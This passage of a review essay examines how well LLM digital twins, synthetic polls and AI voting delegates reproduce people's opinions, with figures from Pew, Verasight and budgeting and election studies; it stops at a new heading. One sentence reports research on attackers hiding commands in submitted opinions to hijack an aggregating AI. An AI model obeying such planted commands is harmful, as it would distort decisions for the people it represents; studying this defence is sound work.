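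These correlations may not carry over to delegates. Judges all answer the same question, while each delegate has information about a different person, which could make their errors less alike. But personal information doesn't always change a model's answers much. Peng and colleagues built digital twins of people from over 500 of each person's earlier answers. The twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal information (an average distance of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2%).

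### How many people is a twin average worth?

Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of all their twins is about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the people's average by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations (σ), which squares to about 0.12σ². The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, or 0.1σ² for ten people.

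Ten is a generous figure, since solving σ²/n = 0.124σ² gives eight people. The calculation also squares an average miss, which understates the average squared miss when some questions go much worse than others. The average of n people typically misses by about 0.8σ/√n, so comparing average misses directly gives about five people. Both results are for a large set of twins, and creating more twins would hardly change them.

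Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure this differently, by simulating answers to questions that people have already answered. They look for the largest number of simulated answers whose margin of error still includes the human average on nearly all the questions. With too many simulated answers, the margin becomes so narrow that it excludes the human average. In their illustration, the human average is 40% and the model's is 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the margin is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more, it no longer includes 40%.

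By this measure, GPT-4o, the best of eight models, was worth about 58 people on opinion questions. In predicting whether pupils would answer maths questions correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The 58 isn't directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' ten, partly because Huang and colleagues use deliberately wide margins of error, which allow more simulated answers.

### Correcting the total with a small human sample

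A few real answers can show how far off the twins are. Prediction-powered inference uses them as follows:

1. Ask a random sample of people the question.
2. Ask their twins the same question, along with the twins of many other people from the same population.
3. Combine the three averages:

estimate = people's average + w × (average of all twins − average of the sampled people's twins).

The weight w sets how much the twins count. A bias that affects all the twins appears in both twin averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

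In the vote with unequal errors, the delegates reported 43% support when the true figure was 55%. Suppose 100 randomly chosen voters say what they want, and 58 of them support the proposal. Of their delegates, 45% vote yes, compared with 43% of all delegates, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many supporters. With a weight of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 58 + 0.6 × (43 − 45) = 56.8%. This is closer to the true 55% than the sample's 58%, even though the delegates' votes alone reversed the result.

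With unlimited twins, the average of all twins has no sampling error. If h is a person's answer and t is their twin's, the estimate's variance is then the variance of h − wt, divided by the number of people asked. The best weight is the covariance of h and t divided by the variance of t. It leaves

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n,

where ρ is the correlation across people between their answers and their twins'. So n people count as n ÷ (1 − ρ²). The last column of the table shows what happens if researchers set w to 1 and the twins' answers vary as much as the people's.

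| Correlation across people | 100 people count as, with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |

Giving weakly correlated twins too much weight therefore makes the estimate less accurate than leaving them out. Twins also add less when their number is limited. At a correlation of 0.7, 100 people plus 1,000 twins of other people give an estimate as precise as one from 180 people.

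*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate the correlation for yes-or-no answers from the two error rates. In the votes above, the correlation is 0.58 with equal errors and 0.60 with unequal errors, so 100 people give the precision of 150 and 157 people, respectively. After correction, the delegates that got the result backwards are slightly more useful than those that got it right. But with 100 people, the standard error falls only from about 5 percentage points to 4, which is still too large to call a 55–45 vote.

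The twins in actual studies add much less. The average correlation in Peng and colleagues' study was 0.197, which makes 100 people count as 104. Wang and colleagues examined 12 psychology experiments, each comparing people in two conditions, and found a median correlation of 0.028 within conditions, which adds the equivalent of less than one person per thousand.

Twins can reproduce a group result without this correlation. In a framing experiment, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes what people pick, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people would answer differently from others who saw the same wording. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' overall effect went slightly in the wrong direction.

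*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the correction to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The models predicted answers from facts such as age, education and income, which a much larger census survey also records. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by 7–12% on average. The best LLMs increased it by less than 3%, though these were small or older models such as GPT-5 mini. An LLM may be more useful for a new question with no past answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5 mini predicted people's answers about as well as a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 responses.

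The correction has limits even with good twins. It treats the human sample as representative, so if supporters are more willing than opponents to take part, the estimate will be too high. Researchers also have to estimate the best weight, and 100 people are barely enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. And the correction fixes only the total, so a person whose delegate voted the wrong way is still misrepresented.

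### Misinforming one's own delegate

People may also mislead their delegates on purpose. Suppose five committee members want to spend 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 million on a project, and their delegates settle on the average, which is 5 million. If the member who wants 6 million tells their delegate 11 million, the average becomes 6 million. If the delegates use the median (the middle value) instead, the result is 5 million with or without the lie. Claiming to want less than 5 million would only move the median further from what this member wants.

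Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, favour the median partly for this reason, but it can produce contradictions when issues are linked. In their example, three experts' median estimates are 26 million workers and €106,000 of output per worker, which implies a GDP of €2,756 billion. Their median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Nor does the protection extend to elections in general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites a classic result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes. (Majority voting between two options is an exception.)

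The median also guards against lying only in the numbers that delegates submit. A person whose delegate misunderstands them can still gain by lying to it. If Bob wants 30% but his delegate would submit 40%, he could claim to want 10%, which would lead it to submit 30%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a similar problem with a median-based way of training AI on several people's ratings. Raters can't gain by reversing their preferences, but they may gain by exaggerating them, partly because the system estimates those preferences imperfectly.

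Chen and colleagues' model of Alice and Bob deals with a milder strategy, which is to withhold information. Each has a preference on a single scale and chooses how much of it to reveal to their stand-in. They cannot lie. Revealing more takes more effort, and revealing everything is infinitely costly. The decision is the average of what the two stand-ins express, and each person wants to minimise

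(own preference − decision)² + cost of revealing.

The assumption about cost implies that nobody reveals everything. But people on opposite sides of the model's prior reveal more than people on the same side. Suppose the prior is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3. With the cost and learning functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations, each reveals two thirds of their preference and relies on the other to help move the decision towards 3, so the decision is 2 even though they agree. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each reveals eight ninths to counter the other. The decision is then 0, the same as if they had met and split the difference.

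Measured by squared distances alone, Alice and Bob as a pair never do better with stand-ins than by taking part themselves. But one of them can do better individually, as Alice does if Bob's stand-in errs in her favor. The pair can also be better off with stand-ins once time is counted, if participating in person takes enough of it. These results assume that the group averages the reported positions and that Alice and Bob report theirs honestly. If they could lie without penalty, opponents would have reason to exaggerate until they reached the ends of the scale.

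## Synthetic polls compared with surveys of real people

A synthetic poll is a survey that LLM personas or digital twins answer instead of people. Pollsters have a reason to want one because few people respond to surveys. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic polls worked.

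In a promising early study, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave an LLM descriptions of thousands of participants in a long-running survey of American voters, and its predictions matched their votes 90% of the time. But knowing a person's party is usually enough to guess their vote, and Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that such methods work much better for majority groups, especially white people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's answers varied far less than real people's, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* summarises all three studies.

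### Pew's 15,000 twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares real and synthetic answers to nearly 300 questions. The people belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a randomly selected group of US adults who take regular surveys. Pew Research Center built a digital twin of each person as follows:

1. The twin's profile listed demographic facts about the person, along with details such as their county, religious attendance and vote in 2024.
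2. Pew added 71 variables from a 2025 survey of the same person's political attitudes, such as whether they think most people can be trusted.
3. GPT-5.1, prompted to write as a social scientist, added observations about what the profile implied.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the survey as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. It saw the questions in the same order and language as the person had.

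Pew did this for three surveys from 2026. The January survey (6,700 people) covered politics, immigration officers and data centres. The March survey (3,398 people) covered world affairs and factual knowledge, and the April survey (4,981 people) covered presidential approval, Iran and sleep.

The error on a question is the average gap between the percentage of people and the percentage of twins choosing each answer. On abortion, for example, 23% of people said it should be legal in all cases, 37% legal in most cases, 28% illegal in most cases and 11% illegal in all cases. The twins' figures were 13%, 49%, 37% and 0%. The gaps are 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, so the error is 10.5 points.

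Across the three surveys, Pew Research Center found an average error of 12.4 points. Two real polls of 1,000 people would typically differ by only one or two points on each answer. An unlucky sample can't explain the gap either, because each twin copies someone who took the real survey. The error was 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.)

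### A blind guess as a baseline

A simple baseline for Pew's average is to guess an equal share for every answer, such as 25% each when there are four. The table shows the error of this guess on five questions for which Pew published all the shares.

| Question | Twins' error (points) | Equal split's error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| When abortion should be legal | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| How much people have heard about data centres | 30.0 | 10.4 |
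| How well "keeps his promises" describes Trump | 24.3 | 7.8 |
| How well "a good role model" describes Trump | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 15.0 | 21.5 |

The equal split is closer to the real result three times out of five. Pew picked many of its examples to illustrate mistakes, so the twins probably do better than this on a typical question. The twins can also show which answer is more popular, which the equal split can't. They estimate that 62% of people support legal abortion in all or most cases, close to the real 60%, while the equal split gives 50%.

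The twins lose points mainly because too many of them choose the same few answers. In the real surveys, every answer option was chosen by at least one person, but 47% of questions had an option that no twin chose, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of the twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of people.

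Pew had expected separate twins to preserve some variety, since two twins with similar profiles could answer differently. But suppose ten similar people each have a 60% chance of saying yes to a question. About six will say yes. If each twin gives its person's most likely answer, all ten twins will say yes, even if the model's 60% estimate is exactly right.

The twins were also too well informed. Nearly all of them (98%) knew which right the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of people, and people chose "not sure" about four times as often as twins did. The twins therefore fail as a poll of public knowledge. It is less clear that this is a flaw in an AI delegate, because people may want a delegate that knows more than they do, but one that always has an opinion misrepresents someone who has none.

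### Exaggerated differences between groups

Stereotypes also distort the twins' answers, and they are very easy to see when a poll compares groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave the stated answer.

| Answer | Groups compared | Real people | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic / other adults | 42 / 25 | 97 / 22 |
| Personal fortunes of $1 billion or more are bad for the country | Democrats / Republicans | 45 / 14 | 86 / 9 |
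| Favourable view of Israel | Republicans / Democrats | 58 / 17 | 95 / 22 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | Republicans / Democrats | 67 / 9 | 93 / 9 |

The twins always put the right group ahead, but they widened the World Cup gap from 17 points to 75. In each row, nearly all the error comes from the group whose real opinions were more evenly divided. Only 9% of Democrats approve of the strikes, for example, so a model that treats all Democrats alike makes few mistakes about them.

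Giving everyone the most likely answer could explain how 67% became 93%. It can't explain the World Cup result, because fewer than half of Hispanic adults said they were likely to follow the tournament. The model must also have overestimated how strongly being Hispanic predicts interest in football.

An error like this can look small in a national total. The twins were off by 55 points for Hispanic adults, but if that group is 17% of the population, the twins' figures imply that 35% of all adults were likely to follow the World Cup, 7 points above the real figure of 28%. Other errors stay large in the total. The twins' figures for how many people accept immigration officers covering their faces were too low by 10 points among Democrats and 32 among Republicans, so their national figure was 17% instead of 38%.

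### Out-of-date opinions

The twins overestimated Trump's approval rating, even though pollsters have published thousands of results that a model could learn from. In January 2026, 37% of real people approved, and in April 34% did, but 46% of the twins approved both times. The real figure was last that high in February 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026).

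Almost all of the error was in the estimates for Republicans. The twins put Republicans' approval of Trump at 88% in both months, when it was 72% and then 69%. The profiles included each person's 2024 vote, and 99% of the twins of Trump voters approved of Trump in January, compared with 84% of the real voters. The model apparently treated a person's 2024 vote as determining their opinion in 2026.

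The problem extends beyond approval ratings. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the twins' average error on those was also 12 points, so past results evidently helped little. On new subjects, the model's answers can fail to reflect that an issue has become prominent. Only 3% of the twins answered that they had heard "a lot" about data centres, compared with 25% of people.

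### Changing the model

Pew also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 13.3 points for GPT and 11.4 for Opus. Although the average errors were similar, the two models' answers gave very different pictures of the public. GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale, while Opus tended to choose the middle.

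| Answer | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |

A pollster who ran only the GPT version would conclude that voters want Congress to fall in line behind the president, while one who ran only the Opus version would conclude the opposite, but too firmly. Neither could detect the error from their own results. Each model was nearly exact on some questions, but Pew found no type of question where either was reliably better, so a pollster could not choose the right model in advance.

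In the last two rows, the average of the two models' estimates is much closer to the truth than either estimate alone. Averaging would not have helped with dissatisfaction, where Opus was already right. When Morris, Leff and Enns combined a GPT model with a Claude model in their own synthetic poll, the overall error hardly changed, because the models shared many biases.

Pew set both models to "low" reasoning, which limits how much they reason before answering. More reasoning might have reduced the errors. The closest evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, who cut their average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points by telling GPT-5.4 to consider the persona's party, past vote, demographics and interest in the news before it answered. The same proportional improvement would reduce Pew's error from 12.4 points to about 10.4.

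Even that estimate is uncertain, because a prompt that spells out what to consider is different from a higher reasoning setting, and Pew's models already had some reasoning and a written analysis of each person. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), an earlier Verasight test, found that adding step-by-step reasoning, voting records and a newer model helped on some questions and hurt on others.

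### From cheap personas to a better synthetic poll

Verasight's first test was much simpler than Pew's. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) used a survey of 1,500 American adults and gave several OpenAI models a few facts about each person, including age, race, income, state, ideology and party. The models' average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, performed best and did better than the newer GPT-5.

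The 4-point figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Morris identified the best model by comparing its answers with the real ones, which a pollster replacing a survey wouldn't have. Even the best model got the winning side wrong on a less familiar subject, whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among real people, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. The model reported 59% in favour, 41% against and nobody undecided.

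For the 2026 report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could:

1. They drew 1,000 people from census records, which supplied age, education, income and location.
2. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 survey interviews filled in each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits.
3. GPT-5.4 gave a probability for every answer to each question, instead of picking one. For instance, a persona might be 65% likely to approve of Trump and 5% likely not to know.
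4. They weighted and added up the probabilities.

The synthetic poll's average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. It was within 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress, about as close as a second real poll of the same size would be. It missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela and by 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC. It was most accurate on the questions that real pollsters already ask regularly. Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if the personas share the same biases.

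Supplying current news made most answers worse. Morris and colleagues gave the personas a research brief that included an estimate of national opinion, and all the personas' answers moved towards that estimate, even when their profiles suggested the opposite view.

The 6.6-point national error isn't directly comparable with Pew's 12.4, because the questions differed. The errors by party are more revealing, since Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between Republicans and Democrats, while these personas understated them. The Republican personas weren't far enough to the right and the Democratic ones weren't far enough to the left, with errors of 11.7 and 13.8 points, about twice the national figure.

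The method may explain the reversal. Asking for probabilities preserves minority opinions within a group, so no group becomes unanimous. Separate models filled in each persona's party, ideology and past vote, so some personas may have combined traits that rarely go together, such as a Republican who voted Democratic and holds liberal views. Pew used each person's real answers, which avoids that problem.

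### Fourteen elections

Most tests of synthetic polls use questions whose answers a model might have seen in training. To rule that out, Verasight used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections.

| | Synthetic polls | Averages of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
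| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors. Removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic polls and 5.1 points for the real ones. So most of the synthetic polls' disadvantage came from a consistent lean in one direction.

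This is modest evidence that real polls were better, because there were only 14 races and the same national swing moved many of them. It is even weaker evidence that the LLM understood the voters, because Verasight had calibrated the personas to the 2024 election results and most states vote much as they did two years earlier. The personas were least accurate for young people, independents and people who did not vote in 2024, whose choices depend least on settled party loyalty.

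### What a total reveals about individuals

Twins can match a poll's total while answering incorrectly for individual people, since shuffling the answers among people doesn't change the total. If the totals differ, though, some twins must be wrong. Among Pew's Democrats, 86% of twins and 45% of people called billion-dollar fortunes bad for the country, so at least 41% of those Democrats must have had a twin that answered incorrectly.

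In Morris's first test, the best model put Trump's approval at 39%, close to the survey's 42%. But about a fifth of the people on each side had a persona that gave the opposite answer, and many of these errors cancelled out. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) object in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that most evaluations of synthetic respondents compare only the overall distribution of answers.

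Pew Research Center notes that LLMs are generally more accurate when researchers ask them directly for a population's percentages than when they simulate individuals. Pew used twins anyway because it wanted to see which people the model got wrong. A direct estimate could be useful to a pollster, but an AI delegate can't use it to predict how its own principal would answer.

The polling company Gallup is testing whether richer information about each person helps AI predict their answers. Its partner, Simile, was founded by Stanford researchers who developed AI agents based on long interviews. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly selected panel, beginning in autumn 2025. Each agent uses one person's interview and survey answers to predict how that person would answer new questions.

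Gallup compares the agents with people both individually and in aggregate. It also plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews age, both weak points for Pew's twins. Marlar and Ritter give no accuracy figures, reporting only that the agents' overall answers were close enough to people's to justify more work, particularly on subjects the interviews had covered. Gallup says it won't use simulated answers for its published population estimates.

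### Predicting the results of experiments

LLMs have done better at predicting how a change in what people read will affect their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants, all from nationally representative US samples. In such experiments, some people might read an argument for a policy before saying whether they support it, while others answer without reading it. The difference between the two groups' answers is the argument's effect.

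GPT-4 simulated how Americans would answer in each experimental condition. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation was also high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

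This is compatible with Pew's results because the same bias in both conditions cancels when researchers subtract one from the other, as it does in the correction with a small human sample. Suppose real support for a policy is 40% without the argument and 46% with it, and the model overestimates support by 20 points in both conditions. Its estimates are then 60% and 66%, and the difference between them is still the correct 6 points.

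Subtracting one result from another cancels the bias only if it is the same in both. In an experiment, the same sort of simulated person appears in both conditions, so a stereotype in the profile affects both about equally. When Pew compared Hispanic adults with everyone else, the profiles differed. The model was 55 points too high for one group and 3 points too low for the other, so its estimate of the difference between them was off by about 58 points.

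Changes over time are hard to predict for a similar reason. In an experiment, the prompt can include the argument that changes people's minds. But Trump's approval fell between January and April because of events outside the survey, and the twins' prompts contained no information about those events.

Predictions can also correlate highly with real effects but get their sizes wrong, since doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. The overestimates may come partly from the same lack of variety that affected Pew's twins. Suppose an argument raises everyone's chance of supporting a policy from 48% to 52%. Real support would rise by about 4 points, but if every simulated person gave their most likely answer, simulated support would jump from 0% to 100%.

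A researcher choosing which of several arguments to test on real people mainly needs to rank them correctly, and a model can help with that even if it estimates every effect at twice its true size. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried the harder case of 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of experts' combined forecasts. Interventions aimed at the same outcome may have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. The overestimated sizes are a serious problem for deciding whether even the best intervention is worth its cost, and correcting them requires results from real people.

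## AI delegates that vote and argue for people

Researchers usually test voting delegates on decisions that people have already made for themselves, because a delegate's vote counts as soon as it is cast. With a synthetic poll, a pollster can still check the results against real answers before anyone acts on them.

### Choosing policies one at a time

Voters normally have to accept a candidate's whole programme. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether AI delegates could choose among individual policies instead. Their data came from Brazucracia, a website that took 67 proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On the site, 267 volunteers saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred, making 8,719 choices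 in all, or about 33 each.

1. Gudiño and colleagues randomly put half the participants in a training group and half in a test group.
2. They wrote up each choice in the training group as a short text describing the person (age, sex, education, location and political leaning) and the two proposals. Every choice appeared twice, once with the proposals in each order.
3. They trained six LLMs further on these texts.
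4. The models received the same kind of description of each person in the test group and predicted that person's choices.

The best model, Llama 2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70%. Guessing would score 50%. The models had extra training on other people's choices but were given only the demographics of the people in the test group, so they could capture differences between kinds of people but not what was particular to one person.

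Gudiño and colleagues compared the LLMs with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always side with Lula's proposals and conservatives with Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal of Lula's and one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time. Every LLM was right at least 80% of the time, and Llama 2 about 86%. The rule can't be applied when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the LLMs were right 65–77% of the time in those cases.

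Gudiño and colleagues conclude that the models capture preferences beyond party lines. The models have learned something besides party, but it could just be which proposals are popular. A harder baseline would always pick the proposal that won more often in the training group.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. This was true even after Gudiño and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of people from each group. Such differences can reverse a close vote when the models' mistakes mostly favour one side.

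### Extending a small sample

The same models could also help estimate what all 267 participants wanted from the choices of a few. For each proposal,

win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times people had to choose between it and another.

Gudiño and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the full group's win rates was explained by win rates from a small sample (R²). A sample of 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30%. When an LLM trained on that sample also predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, R² rose to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, adding the LLM's predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

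The small sample leaves a lot of room for improvement. Thirteen people make about 425 choices, so each proposal comes up only about 13 times, and chance alone would typically shift its win rate by 14 percentage points. A model that predicts even roughly what Brazilians like can remove much of that error. Changing which demographic facts the model received made little difference, which suggests that the gain came mainly from predicting what is popular. A majority vote of the six models was no better than a single model.

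Gudiño and colleagues pooled the predicted choices with the real ones. Prediction-powered inference would correct for the model's bias, but this method leaves any bias in the estimate. Some biases would not affect R² either, since it stays the same if a model exaggerates all the differences between proposals by the same factor. The "population" was the volunteers, who included more liberals than conservatives, so the result does not show that 13 people and an LLM can measure opinion in Brazil.

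In another version, the model learned some of a person's choices and predicted the rest. This improved the estimate more than predicting new people's choices from their demographics did. In the lotteries, too, a person's past choices were more useful than a description of the person.

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes the same study with the same six models, so the accuracy figures still describe LLMs from 2024 or earlier. The thesis adds a study of political parties, in which agents built from the records of individual Swiss lawmakers deliberate to produce a party position. It also examines attackers who write an "opinion" containing hidden commands to the AI that combines everyone's views, and concludes that models that reason before answering are harder to hijack this way.

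### Dividing up a city budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects their city should pay for. A ballot may list dozens of projects, which makes a delegate's job harder than choosing between two policies. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the votes of 180 university students in an experiment on how Zurich might spend 60,000 Swiss francs. The ballot had 24 projects, one for each combination of four districts, three themes (nature, culture and transport) and two prices.

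Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B each cast 180 ballots. In one version, every agent knew only that it was a student in Zurich. In another, it received a persona based on one student's survey answers, such as a strong preference for transport and little concern about cost. They measured how similar the overall rankings of the projects were with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of projects in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

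The table shows the results when each voter picked exactly five projects. The middle column is an approximate conversion of the study's overlap scores.

| Delegates | Projects in common with the student's five | τ with the students' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 1.0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 1.2 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 with personas | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 2.3 | 0.54 |

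Even the best delegates got fewer than half of a student's projects right. Their combined ranking was more accurate because some of the individual errors cancelled out. It put 77% of pairs of projects in the same order as the students' ranking.

The personas helped, but GPT-4 followed them too closely. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite theme, while GPT-4's delegates gave a larger share. Someone who says transport matters most may still vote for a park across town because other people need it. Shopping agents similarly overreacted when they were told that a customer was on a tight budget.

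### Ballot format, order and variety

Yang and colleagues also tried ballots on which voters could approve any number of projects, rank their top five, or divide ten points among projects. The students' overall ranking changed little between formats, with an average τ of 0.81. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2, which also often assigned more than ten points.

The order of the list mattered too. Reversing it reshuffled Llama 2's ranking, with a τ of −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but some of its lowest-ranked projects moved up when only the projects' ID numbers changed. People can be sensitive to order as well, but the students' experiment did not test for this. Each delegate gave a convincing explanation for its vote whatever the order, so a user who read only their own delegate's reasons would have no cause to suspect the effect.

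The delegates' votes were also too uniform. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about five. Raising the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, made the ballots more varied, but these agents had no personas, so the added variety was random and did not reflect what each delegate's principal wanted. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two GPT-4 ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no projects in common, and lowered τ only from 0.39 to 0.37.

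### A voting rule that hides mistakes

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) repeated the exercise with a real 2023 budget vote in the Swiss city of Aarau and with three American presidential elections. It compared ballots by how they ordered each pair of options. On this measure, delegates matched individual Americans 84.5% of the time, but individual voters in Aarau only 5.7% of the time. But the winning projects in Aarau matched about 70% on average under two voting rules designed to give different groups of voters a fair share.

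Aarau actually used one of these rules, the method of equal shares. It splits the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. Suppose 100 voters divide 100,000 francs, or 1,000 each. A bench costing 5,000 needs only five supporters who haven't spent their shares. If 30 people want the bench but the delegates for 20 of them don't vote for it, it can still win with the other ten votes.

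Majumdar and colleagues call fair voting rules "resilient" to AI errors and recommend them as a safeguard. But this resilience also means that the result depends only partly on how people vote. In Aarau, for example, 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters dropped out. A good match between the two sets of winners is therefore weak evidence that the delegates' votes reflected what people wanted. The usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, produced a worse match. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

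They also suggest that delegates could make up for low turnout by voting for people who would otherwise abstain. To test this, they used survey answers to identify voters who seemed likely to abstain, for example because they cared little about politics, and removed their ballots. Adding AI votes for these people restored more of the original result than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. But everyone in the data had voted. People who stay at home may want different things from voters who resemble them, and there are no ballots to check their delegates against.

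### Which way the mistakes lean

When an LLM recommended parties to German voters, its mistakes favoured the far-right AfD. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) used an LLM to recommend a party to people who had taken a large German election survey. It compared the advice with that of an expert model, which matches each person's views to experts' ratings of the parties and gives more weight to the issues that person cares about. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. The LLM recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to 20%. Only 15% said they had voted for it.

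Some AfD voters may have hidden their choice from the survey, which could explain part of the gap between 15% and the other two figures. Hidden votes can't explain why the LLM and the expert model differ, since both worked from the same people's views. At least 9% of the sample must have received a recommendation for the AfD from the LLM but not from the expert model. The LLM also hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW, so supporters of those parties would have lost most of their votes if the recommendations had been cast as ballots.

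A model's own default position can influence how it votes as a delegate. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) measured these defaults by giving nine LLMs the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums without asking them to represent anyone. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposal came from the left or the right. Votes also changed with the language of the booklet. The least consistent model gave the same answer across languages only half the time, and the most consistent did so 98% of the time. A model's position on a general political questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Checking a delegate's politics with a questionnaire may therefore reveal little about how it will vote on an actual law.

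### A high score without any principals

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online organisations that run financial services by vote, usually with more votes for members who hold more of the organisation's digital tokens. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an LLM vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average member. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using the LLM in place of an average voter.

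The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The LLM didn't represent any particular member, and was told to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long run. A member who votes for the losing side has not made a mistake, so 76.6% is not a benchmark for a delegate. Most of the proposals were also easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 contested proposals, the LLM chose the winning option 54.2% of the time.

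In those contested votes, it agreed with 67% of the people who voted, but they held only 45% of the voting power. So whether it matched the group depends on whether one counts people or tokens.

### Delegates and trustees

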